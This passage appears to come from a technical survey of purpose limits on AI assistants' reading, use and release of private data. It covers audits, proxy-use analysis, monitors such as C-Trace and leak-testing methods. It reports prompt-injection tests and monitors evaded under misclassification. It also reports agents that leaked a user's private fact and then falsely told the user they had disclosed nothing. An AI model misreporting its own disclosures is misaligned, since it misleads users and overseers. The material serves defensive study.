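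The system also has to find out what a request is for. Byun and colleagues have users state the purpose of each request, and acknowledge that this requires complete trust in the users. A company could instead register each program with a fixed purpose, but Byun and colleagues note that this doesn't work for complex programs that use data for several purposes. An AI assistant is usually such a program. The system could also guess the purpose from context, such as when a shipping employee looks up an address during business hours.

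This approach mainly limits what an assistant can read. Byun and colleagues explicitly don't address where information flows after it is read, so an assistant that opens Ruth's calendar for "booking" could still use what it learns there to choose engineers for Singapore.

### Purpose as the goal of a plan

Purpose-based access control requires someone to state the purpose of each request. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), Tschantz, Datta and Wing propose a definition meant to let an auditor work out the purpose instead. Under their definition, an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible.

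Their main example is a doctor who takes a patient's X-ray at a hospital and sends the record to a private practice that the doctor owns. Hospital rules allow this for treatment but not for profit. To tell which it was, the auditor builds a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of planning. It lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each result, and a reward that measures how well each action serves the purpose. The value of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

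Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′), summed over the possible next situations s′.

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *V(s′)* is the most the doctor could still achieve from *s′*, and γ is a number below 1 that makes delayed rewards count for less. In the example, a diagnosis is worth 12. The X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. Otherwise the doctor has to send the record to the practice, whose test works 80% of the time. With γ set at 0.9 for illustration, the values are:

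| X-ray | Best value without sending the record | Value of sending it first |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 12 | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 |
| Unclear | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 |

Sending the record is therefore part of the best treatment plan only if the X-ray is unclear. It still counts as for treatment if the test then fails, because what matters is the plan, not the outcome. It also doesn't have to be the only way to reach a diagnosis. If an MRI scan would have worked equally well, either choice would be for treatment.

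The auditor's procedure is as follows.

1. Compute the best plans for the permitted purpose.
2. Compare each action in the log with the best action available at the time. If it has a lower value, the doctor was not following a best plan for that purpose.
3. Look for actions that add nothing, such as sending the record after making the diagnosis. These also count as violations.
4. If the log passes both checks, treat the audit as inconclusive.

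The audit is inconclusive because a forbidden plan can involve the same actions as a permitted one. If the X-ray is unclear, a doctor will send the record whether they care only about the patient or only about the fee. Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove from a log that someone acted only for a permitted purpose. They don't find this very troubling, since a doctor motivated by the fee at least does the right thing.

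A rule that forbids one purpose is easier to check in one respect, because the auditor knows that the doctor complied if no profit-seeking plan includes the logged actions. If such a plan does include them, the auditor can concentrate on cases where profit would explain the actions but treatment would not.

Tschantz and colleagues also surveyed how people understand the word "purpose". The answers matched their definition much more closely than an older one based on whether an action furthers the purpose. But people often pursue several purposes at once. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, explain that a single plan may then contain actions for different purposes, and that their method can't always separate them. The same problem arises with a travel assistant, which may try to save money, avoid late nights and follow company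 policy in a single booking.

### Planning as if a fact were unknown

An auditor can see a doctor send a record, but can't see which facts in the record influenced a decision. Tschantz, Datta and Wing, in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, extend the planning account to cover this. Their example is an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing. It may still look up a visitor in its database, and the record it gets back may include gender. It has three ads, with these rewards:

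| Ad | Shown to a woman | Shown to a man | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

A network that uses gender shows ad 1 to women and ad 3 to men. One that has no information about a visitor's gender, and treats both as equally likely, does best with ad 2. The promise therefore requires the network to show everyone ad 2, even though it has the information to do better.

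The auditor treats any two observations that differ only in the forbidden information as the same observation. The network must then choose the plan that would be best if it couldn't tell them apart. Tschantz and colleagues call this method simulating ignorance. The earlier condition for the Singapore decision treats calendars with the same unavailable hours as the same calendar.

Tschantz and colleagues give two definitions of compliance. The *cognitive* definition requires the agent to actually choose its plan in this way. They prove that this implies noninterference for the forbidden information. The *behaviourist* definition requires only that the agent's actions match some plan it could have chosen in this way. An auditor working from a log alone can check only the behaviourist definition.

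The behaviourist definition does not constrain how a system chooses between two equally good plans. Suppose ad 2 comes in two equally effective versions, and the network shows one to women and the other to men. Each choice looks fine by itself, but anyone who knows the pattern can tell a visitor's gender from the ad. Similarly, if two hotels in Lyon suit a trip like Ruth's equally well, the assistant could always choose the one nearer the hospital for employees it infers are ill, and each booking would pass the audit.

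An auditor can sometimes detect this by comparing how the agent treats different people. A designer can also make the agent commit to a plan before it learns the forbidden fact, or make sure only one plan is best. But the auditor would gain little by objecting to the hotel choice on grounds of purpose, because that choice doesn't serve the purpose any better than the alternative.

This account defines a use limit. The network may hold data on a visitor's gender, as long as gender doesn't affect which ad it shows. The definition suits software better than people in one way, because a company can enforce the cognitive version by giving the planner only the blurred data. A doctor can't forget a patient's record, whereas the planner can choose engineers using only a list of unavailable hours that is too coarse to show Ruth's pattern.

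Auditing a language model's log afterwards is harder. The method assumes that the agent plans optimally, so it may flag a violation when the agent only planned badly or understood the situation differently. An assistant that books a slightly worse flight could fail the audit without having used anything forbidden. Someone also has to score everything that makes a trip good or bad, and small changes in those scores could change the verdict.

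### Stand-ins for a protected trait

Making a program ignore Ruth's diagnosis field doesn't stop it from using her taxi rides to a hospital. Datta, Fredrikson and Ko (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, address this with a definition of *proxy use*. A program uses a proxy for protected information if some intermediate result in its calculation

1. is strongly associated with the protected information, and
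2. is likely to have a causal effect on the program's final output.

Suppose a program ranks engineers for the Singapore job like this:

```
gaps   = afternoons_unavailable(calendar)
trips  = hospital_taxi_rides(purchases)
strain = gaps * trips
score  = experience - strain
```

Ruth's colleague Tom has many gaps because he climbs, but he takes no taxis to the hospital, so his *strain* is zero. Someone who visits a sick relative in the evenings may have many trips but no gaps. Only people like Ruth, who have many of both, get a large value for *strain*, so *strain* predicts illness much better than either input does, and it also lowers their scores. Checking the inputs one at a time could miss this, so the definition covers intermediate results.

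Proxy use requires both conditions. If the program calculated *strain* for an expense report but left it out of the score, *strain* would be associated with illness but would not affect the ranking, so this would not be proxy use. Using *experience* would not be proxy use either, because it affects the ranking but presumably has little to do with illness.

Datta and colleagues' analysis for detecting proxy use returns a *witness*, the part of the program responsible for that use. Here that would be the line that calculates *strain*. Someone then has to judge whether the use is inappropriate, since not every use of a proxy is. If it is, a repair algorithm changes the program so that it provably no longer uses the proxy, while trying to preserve its accuracy. In this example, the simplest repair would be to give everyone the same *strain*.

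Suppose the company makes that repair and instead subtracts the number of afternoons each engineer will miss in Singapore. That number may also be strongly associated with illness, and it affects the ranking. The definition can identify the calculation, but Ruth's rule left open whether those afternoons should count against her, so a person still has to decide.

Proxy use is another way to define a use limit, and a more demanding one than ignoring a single field. It doesn't restrict what the program may read or release. Like taint tracking, it is hard to apply to a language model because the model has no line labelled *strain*. If the company has the model write a short ranking program and uses only that program to choose engineers, an analyst can inspect the program instead. The analysis wouldn't cover the model's reasons for writing it that way.

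### Purpose as a boundary on what survives

An agent may have to read far more than it needs to keep. *Purpose IR* (2026), by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks an agent, "Do I have a meeting reminder?" To answer, the agent reads a notification that includes the sender's name, a time, an office location, a phone number and the full text. All of this may help it recognise a reminder, but the user asked only for a yes or no. An ordinary agent could easily copy the rest into its plans, summaries, memory and messages to other agents.

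Purpose IR separates permission to use something as evidence from permission to keep it. "IR" stands for "intermediate representation", a form between the user's words and the running program. Purpose IR works in five steps.

1. A small language model reads the request, but none of the user's data, and proposes what the system needs to find out.
2. Ordinary code turns the proposal into a graph and checks it. Every item to look for must be on a fixed list, such as "meeting reminder" or "meeting link". Broad containers such as "message body" are not allowed.
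3. Software written for the particular kind of agent finds the evidence in the notification.
4. The system works through the graph. Only its starting points, called leaves, may use the notification. Later steps receive the leaves' results but can't go back to the text.
5. The system builds a new record containing only the results that the graph marks for release.

For the meeting reminder, the graph has a single leaf, which checks whether a reminder exists. The result, which can be yes, no or unresolved, goes directly into the record, without the time, location or phone number.

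A request to send a meeting's link and time to an assistant requires a larger graph. Two leaves find the link and the time, another step combines them, and a final step sends the result to the assistant. If the notification contains two different links and only one was requested, the system withholds the link instead of guessing or sending both.

Chen and colleagues prove a property they call *purpose noninterference*. Let *O₁* and *O₂* be two sets of data the agent might read, let *C(ℓ, O)* be the result of leaf *ℓ*, and let *F(O)* be the facts in the final record. Then

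if C(ℓ, O₁) = C(ℓ, O₂) for every leaf ℓ that feeds a released result, then F(O₁) = F(O₂).

For example, a reminder of a budget meeting and a reminder of a meeting with Ruth's kidney specialist must leave the same record, because the leaf returns "yes" for both. The proof depends on several conditions:

- each leaf must find what it is supposed to find, and nothing else;
- each later step must use only earlier results and values fixed in the graph, and produce the declared type of output;
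- the final record must take its facts only from results marked for release;
- the same results must always lead to the same record.

The property covers the facts in the record but not its formatting or the side effects of an agent's actions. It also assumes the graph is correct. If the small model misinterprets the request, the system enforces the wrong purpose.

Like the earlier odd-or-even rule, purpose noninterference allows every inference that follows from the permitted answer. If "dialysis appointment" were on the list of things to look for, Ruth's manager could ask whether she had one, and the record would correctly contain only "yes".

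Chen and colleagues tested the system on 1,200 cases, split equally among three kinds of agent software. An automatic checker examined each record for unauthorised content and for the result the user needed.

| Method | Nothing unauthorised kept | Needed result kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 24.7% | 80.5% | 23.9% |
| Filter guided by the request | 96.2% | 26.5% | 25.3% |
| FIDES, adapted for the test | 99.1% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
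| Purpose IR | 99.6% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

When the researchers removed the step that builds a new record from released results, the figure fell from 99.6% to 34.9%, so that step provides most of the protection. A flat list of permitted fields did as well as the graph in this test, because none of the cases required combining results.

A separate set of 300 requests did require such combinations. The graph was correct for 194 of them with the small model, which has 0.8 billion parameters, and for 288 with a 27-billion-parameter model. Purpose IR's 83.3% may therefore improve with a better model. But the fixed list of things to look for limits how far these results apply to open-ended requests such as planning a trip.

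Chen and colleagues also tested Purpose IR on 493 cases from PrivacyLens, an existing benchmark that tests whether an agent's final action reveals something private. Purpose IR was both safe and adequately helpful in 77.3% of cases, compared with 66.9% for the next-best method. It avoided leaks in 86.6%, well below the 99.6% in the main test. The adapted FIDES avoided leaks in 95.9% but was adequately helpful in only 37.3%. An old, small language model judged these results, so differences of a few points are not very informative.

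Purpose IR is a release limit that treats the agent's own memory as a recipient. It could keep Ruth's assistant from saving a note about her dialysis after checking whether she is free on Wednesday. It isn't a derivation limit, because the agent plans outside the graph, where the model can still conclude that she is ill.

### Monitors for declared purposes

A company may prefer to declare an assistant's purposes once instead of deriving a new one from each request. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes C-Trace, a monitor that checks an agent's messages and tool calls against such a declaration. The company lists the permitted purposes, the kinds of data each one needs, and the purpose of each tool. For example, a shopping assistant might have a "support" purpose, which needs an email address and an order number, and a "marketing" purpose,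 which needs only an email address.

Before each step takes effect, the monitor checks four rules based on the GDPR:

- The person has consented to the purpose, unless the purpose has another legal basis that the policy recognises.
- The company has declared the purpose.
- A tool call contains only the kinds of data that its purposes need.
- Nothing identifies a person who has already asked for their data to be erased.

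The monitor keeps a history of the session, unlike filters that look at one message at a time. If a user writes "I already consented to marketing yesterday", the monitor ignores the claim and looks for a record from the company's consent system.

The rule about data has a simple form. If *C(e)* is the set of data types in a tool call *e*, the monitor requires

C(e) ⊆ the union of needed(p) over every purpose p of the call.

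The union makes the rule looser for calls with several purposes. If "booking" needs Ruth's calendar and "expenses" needs her purchases, a call for both purposes is allowed to contain both sets of data, which together reveal the pattern of her treatment.

Kahani and colleagues tested four agents with 400 attack dialogues each. They had the underlying model, GPT-4o mini, carry out requests without objecting, so that the results would reflect the monitor and not the model's caution. When the monitor identified every data type correctly, no attack succeeded and it blocked no legitimate requests. When it missed 10% of data types at random, up to 12% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked got through. When it missed 50%, up to 60% did. When it instead falsely detected data types at a rate of 10%, it blocked up to 16% of legitimate requests.

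According to the paper, the perfect score comes from a test of the rules' logic and doesn't guarantee anything about real deployments. The monitor used simple text patterns to recognise data, and the random errors don't reproduce every way a real classifier fails. The rules follow one reasonable interpretation of the GDPR and leave out duties that a monitor can't check during a conversation, such as assessing risks beforehand.

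In Ruth's case, the difficult part is recognising the data. A pattern that matches names of illnesses would miss a request for low-potassium meals. Because each tool has a declared purpose, the monitor may label a calendar search "booking" even if the assistant then uses the result for staffing. C-Trace can restrict what a tool receives and what a message discloses, but it doesn't check how the model uses what it has read.

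### Who may define or widen the purpose

A rule tied to a purpose is only as strict as the purpose, so it matters who can change it:

| Method | Main limit | Who defines the purpose | What would widen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-based access control | Reading | The company and, for some data, the person concerned; whoever makes a request states its purpose | A false statement of purpose |
| Planning audit | Use | The auditor, by choosing what to reward | A broader reward |
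| Proxy-use analysis | Use | Whoever judges which stand-ins are acceptable | Accepting more of them |
| Purpose IR | Release | The person making the request, within a fixed list | A broader request or a longer list |
| C-Trace | Release | The author of the company's policy | More purposes, or more data for each |

The user's request can define the purpose because it describes the task at hand, but a manager could also request an inference that the limits should prevent. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which a request can narrow an agent's permissions but never extend them. The system turns the user's message into a short-lived certificate that lists the permitted kinds of action, the data involved and any limits. If someone asks for a summary of recent records, the system hides the tool for exporting them, even if the agent normally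 has permission to use it. An instruction inside an attached document can't change the certificate.

Zhu and Wang distinguish two guarantees. The first is that the agent can't exceed the company's standing policy, however badly the system misreads the request. The second, that the agent stays within the request itself, is weaker and depends on an accurate certificate and a correct account of what each tool does. In their end-to-end tests, no unsafe action went ahead, but the system accepted 9% to 27% of unsafe proposals as drafts. A stricter version removed these drafts but made the agent considerably less useful.

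In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Microsoft researchers Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) give the user's request even less authority. Their system builds a profile of an agent's purpose from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration, in that order of precedence. A lower source can add details but can't permit what a higher one forbids. The system judges the request against this profile rather than treating the request as part of the purpose. In tests covering 35 agents, the profile raised the F1 score for recognising harmless-looking requests outside an agent's purpose from 8% to 76%. Copty and colleagues caution that the underlying policies may be incomplete or inconsistent, and that the profile may misrepresent them.

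With such a profile, a manager couldn't turn the travel assistant into a tool for investigating absences just by asking. But Ruth's employer is at the top of the order, and if it added "assessing fitness to travel" to the assistant's purposes, her dialysis would become relevant and the assistant could infer it without exceeding its purpose. The profile would not prevent that change, though the law might forbid it.

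Purpose-based access control could give Ruth some protection, because a prohibition on an individual record overrides any purpose the company allows. She could permit "booking" and prohibit "staffing" for her calendar, and the company could let requests narrow those permissions. But the company administers the database, so her prohibition would need safeguarding from the people who can edit it.

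## Testing whether a limit holds

A company that restricts what its assistant may read, use and release has to check that the restrictions work, and it can't rely on the assistant's own account. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents that learned a private fact on one site and then had to choose an option on another. In 34.5% of the sessions where an agent's choice revealed the fact, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing personal.

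A more reliable test has five steps:

1. Run the system on pairs of inputs that differ only in the protected fact.
2. Train a decoder to tell the two kinds of output apart.
3. Subtract what an observer would guess anyway.
4. Inspect what the agent read and stored, as well as what it said.
5. Measure how much useful work the limit prevents.

### Running the system on pairs

The company should use invented employees, so that the test doesn't expose real ones. It has to decide what each pair of employees should have in common, because a real illness also changes a person's calendar and purchases. For the Singapore decision, it could invent two engineers with the same experience and the same unavailable hours. One takes taxis to a hospital and has emailed a hotel about potassium, while the other takes taxis to a climbing wall and has emailed a hotel about parking. Under Ruth's rule, the assistant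 should propose each engineer equally often.

One pair of runs is sometimes enough to expose a leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which an agent reads an account number and then an email with a hidden instruction. When the researchers change the account number, the agent makes a different web request, so anyone who can see its requests can tell the two runs apart.

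The evidence is usually less clear, because an agent's behaviour varies for reasons unrelated to the secret. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) changed only a technical setting that affected the order of an agent's list of tools. This changed the outcome of the attack in up to 17% of an agent's test cases. A tester should therefore also run identical inputs several times to see how much the outputs vary when the secret stays the same.

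Even then, counting how often paired runs disagree can hide a leak. Suppose the assistant books a morning flight for 50% of healthy employees and 60% of ill ones. A healthy run and an ill run disagree half the time:

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5.

But two healthy runs also disagree half the time, so the tester can detect the leak only by comparing how often each group gets a morning flight.

The order in which runs are generated can also distort a test. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) trained a classifier on 244 pairs of agent runs that differed only in a protected value. At one stage it identified the right member of the pair 56.6% of the time, above the 50% expected by chance. However, they had always generated the same member of each pair first, so the classifier might have detected the order instead of the protected value. They didn't count the result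 as a leak, and they recommend randomising the order or generating each run several times.

### Training a decoder

A general-purpose model that looks for stated secrets will miss subtler signals, such as the length of a reply or a number the assistant avoids. Fairoze and colleagues trained decoders that picked up both. The company should train its decoder on some of the invented employees and test it on others. The decoder should receive everything the observer could see, including message timing and the choice of hotel.

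Suppose the company tests it on 2,000 outputs, half of them about ill employees, and it classifies 1,060 correctly, or 53%. Guessing would get 1,000 right on average, with a standard deviation of

√(2,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 22.4.

The decoder's score is 60 above that average, or about 2.7 standard deviations. Luck alone would produce a score this high less than once in 200 tests, so this is good evidence of a leak. The evidence would be much weaker if the company had tried 200 decoders and reported the best one, or if the 2,000 outputs came from only a few employees.

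If the decoder makes mistakes equally often about ill and healthy employees, its guesses carry

1 + 0.53 log₂ 0.53 + 0.47 log₂ 0.47 ≈ 0.003 bits per output.

That small advantage can add up over many messages. If each message about an employee allowed an independent guess with a 53% chance of being right, a majority vote would be right about 73% of the time with 100 messages and about 97% with 1,000. Real messages about the same person resemble each other, so accuracy would probably improve more slowly.

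Now suppose a different test looks for outright disclosures and finds none in 1,000 independent trials. The true rate, *p*, may still be above zero. The highest rate that would produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.3%. An assistant that sends 10,000 messages a year could therefore disclose something in up to 30 of them. This calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. Running ten requests 100 times each would say little about an eleventh.

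An observer with a better decoder might learn more than either result suggests. The 0.003 bits are an estimate of what this decoder extracted, and "no disclosures" means none that the checker recognised. In an extreme case, a message could contain the diagnosis in encrypted form, and the company's decoder would do no better than chance even though anyone with the key could read the diagnosis every time.

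Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, gives a less extreme example. Two programs estimated when 16 invented people usually woke and went to sleep, based on logs of their activity. Al Ameen added activity chosen to mislead the first program, and its correct answers fell from 21 to 11 out of 32. The second program, which was not used to choose the additions, improved from 16 to 18. A company that adjusts its assistant until one decoder fails should therefore test the result with another.

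### Subtracting what an observer would guess anyway

If 10% of employees are ill, an observer who always guesses "healthy" is right 90% of the time without reading anything. Testing on equal numbers of ill and healthy employees solves this problem for a yes/no fact, but the problem is harder to solve when a test covers many different facts about a person or company.

Al Ameen's paper is about measuring what a body of text, such as a company's public documents, lets a reader infer. A common method is to compare the reader's answers with the private truth. Al Ameen shows that the resulting score mixes three things:

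score = L × R + G.

*L* is the share of the private facts that the text states or implies. *R* is the share of those facts that the reader gets right. *G* is the share of all the facts that the reader gets right by luck, without support from the text.

Suppose a test covers 100 facts and the text supports 30 of them. A reader gets 24 of those 30 right, guesses the other 70, and gets 35 of the guesses right. It scores 59%, although the text supports only 30% of the facts. A second reader that gets the same 24 right but says it doesn't know the other 70 would score only 24%, even though it learned just as much from the text.

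Al Ameen tested six readers, four of them language models, on 128 questions about 16 invented companies. For 56 of the questions, no reader ever gave the correct answer. Always giving the most common answer was right for 479 of 1,842 facts (26%), and for 798 of 1,515 (53%) in a different set of questions about 16 invented people. Many of the correct guesses about companies were "no" to questions such as whether an acquisition was pending. Companies don't announce that no acquisition is pending, so a correct "no" doesn't show that anything leaked.

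A quotation doesn't prove that the text revealed an answer, either. The four language models had to quote evidence for their answers. Among correct answers with accurate quotations, the quoted passages established the answer in 65% of cases for the best model and 3% for the worst.

Measuring *L* directly would require someone to judge whether the text supports each fact. Al Ameen avoided this by planting 235 facts in new articles, so the text was known to support them. A program that didn't use a language model recovered 188 of them, but Al Ameen had improved it using those same articles. When an independent model restated the facts in unfamiliar wording, the program recovered only 38 of the 233 that a checker had confirmed. The company could test its decoder the same way, by planting clues about illnesses in test messages and counting how many the decoder catches. If it catches few of them,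 its failure to find clues in other messages is only weak evidence that there are none.

Tests of an agent's choices also need a baseline. An agent might register for an event through the user's trade union because it knows the user is a member, or because it prefers that option anyway. Shahriar and colleagues varied which option matched the user's secret, and also ran sessions in which the agent had never seen the secret. Every page offered a neutral option, and the user had told the agent not to reveal personal details. Across six models, agents that knew the secret still chose the matching option in 61.1% of sessions.

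### Inspecting what the agent read and stored

An assistant can pass all these tests even if it read far more than it needed. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in 1,182 invented tasks that involved no attacker. Before running a model, the researchers listed the minimum data each task required and confirmed that the agent could complete the task with it.

The test has two parts. The first searches the results of the agent's tool calls for listed sensitive items outside that minimum. The second comes after the task. With its tools switched off, the agent answers a question designed to draw out a protected fact, and another model judges whether the answer reveals it. These are the results for four of the ten models:

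| Model | Tasks completed | Read something unnecessary and sensitive | Revealed a protected fact when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5% | 6.8% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 52.0% | 57.5% |

The first and last rows show the extremes for both reading and revealing. Newer models may behave differently. When Zhang and colleagues tested five models with an added privacy instruction, unnecessary reading fell by 3.7 to 12.7 percentage points, but more than half of it remained in every model.

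One group of tasks concerned inference. For example, a shop's AI assistant has to report a customer's loyalty points and delivery status. If it also opens the purchase list and finds prenatal vitamins and baby furniture, it can infer a pregnancy that no record mentions. The first part of the test checks for the purchases, and the second checks for the inferred pregnancy. On average, agents revealed the protected fact more often in this group (53.3%) than in any other.

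However, this method can't show that an assistant obeyed a derivation limit. Booking a flight requires Ruth's calendar, so an assistant that inferred her illness from the calendar alone would pass the first part. If it then named her illness in the second part, it might have drawn that conclusion only because someone asked. The follow-up question tests what the assistant can conclude from the data it still has, not what it concluded while working.

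A tester should also check the agent's internal messages and saved notes. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for protected data in seven places, including shared memory and execution logs. They found it much more often in the inputs and outputs of tools than in final answers.

### Reconstructing influence from a log

Finding private data in an agent's log doesn't show whether the data affected what the agent did. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program that reads the log after a run and tries to identify which sources influenced which actions.

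1. It builds a graph of tool calls and stored data. Labels stay attached to saved notes, so the graph can connect a document read on Monday to an email sent on Thursday.
2. For each sensitive action, it checks whether material from a source appears in it. It looks for a planted marker, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning.
3. If it finds none, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action if neutral text had replaced the source.

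The third step resembles a paired run, but the model only predicts the second run. Actually repeating the task would give stronger evidence.

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark called TaintBench, with 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, a source influences a sensitive action. In the other half, both are present but unconnected. They compared NeuroTaint with the label rules from FIDES:

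| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Real influences detected, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| F1 score | 0.928 | 0.522 |
| Influences on the choice of action detected, out of 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Influences across sessions or agents detected, out of 30 | 28 | 5 |

FIDES did no better than chance here, but Costa and colleagues designed it to block risky actions, not to detect actual influence, so the comparison doesn't show that it fails as a protection. Cai and colleagues' version also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which may be due to how they set it up. On two existing security benchmarks, the two systems scored almost the same.

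NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where an output merely covered the same topic as a source. An assistant's messages about Ruth's trip will often overlap with her calendar and email, so many warnings might be false. Even a correct warning wouldn't show whether the influence was allowed, since her flight times are supposed to depend on her calendar. NeuroTaint also works only after the run, so it can't stop a message from going out.

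### Measuring lost usefulness

An assistant can leak less simply by doing less, so the company should run the same tasks with the limit on and off and compare how many the assistant completes. In PrivacyPeek, the model that read the least unnecessary data also completed the fewest tasks, so Zhang and colleagues also report the rate of unnecessary reading among completed tasks only.

Bounite and Iklassov found a similar problem in tests of defences against prompt injection. Where they could confirm that a defence had reduced successful attacks, 35% to 69% of the attacks it stopped ended with the agent calling no tools. The benchmark also gave an attack success rate of 0% when the model's server had rejected every request. They recommend recording such failed runs as a third outcome, separate from the attack succeeding or failing.

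The tasks should include some in which the assistant ought to share private information, such as asking a hotel for the meals Ruth has approved. Otherwise, a system that withholds everything about her could get a perfect score.

### What tests and proofs can establish

Tests can show that a limit fails, but no number of passed tests can prove that it always holds, because some untested request might break it. If the assistant tells a hotel even once that an employee invented for the test is on dialysis, it has broken the release limit. Evidence that it has broken a use limit is usually a difference in frequencies, so there is some chance of a false alarm.

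Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how much a limited search can miss. They planted secrets in language models and recorded the reply to every prompt in a set of 4,096. In 30 combinations of model and secret, at least one prompt produced a leak. On average, a random sample of 256 prompts would miss every leak in about 41% of those combinations.

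They also prove that confirming a reported leak is easy, while certifying that no prompt causes one is *co-NP-complete* for models in general, even without randomness. Roughly, this means no known method is fast in every case. Some restricted kinds of model are easier to certify. Their definition of a leak depends on a fixed, efficient judge, so even a complete certificate would not cover information that the judge can't detect.

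A proof can avoid much of this difficulty by covering the code around the model instead of the model itself. LLMbda's guarantee, for example, holds whatever the model writes. But such proofs rest on assumptions about the real system, and the company has to check those separately:

| Assumption | How the company could test it |
|---|---|
| Every data source has the right label | Plant a unique marker in each source and look for it where its label should not let it go |
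| Each tool sends data only where its description says | Send an invented record through the tool and trace who receives it |
| Observers see only what the proof takes into account | Train a decoder on message timing, web requests and logs |
| A model that checks messages recognises disclosures | Give it paraphrased secrets and count the ones it misses |

These tests can reveal a false assumption, but passing them doesn't prove that an assumption is true.

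The results also apply only to the configuration the company tested. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same model with the same prompts, tools and tasks in eight agent frameworks. The rate of unauthorised disclosure ranged from 0.29% to 43.38%, so a company that switches frameworks should repeat its tests even if it keeps the same model.
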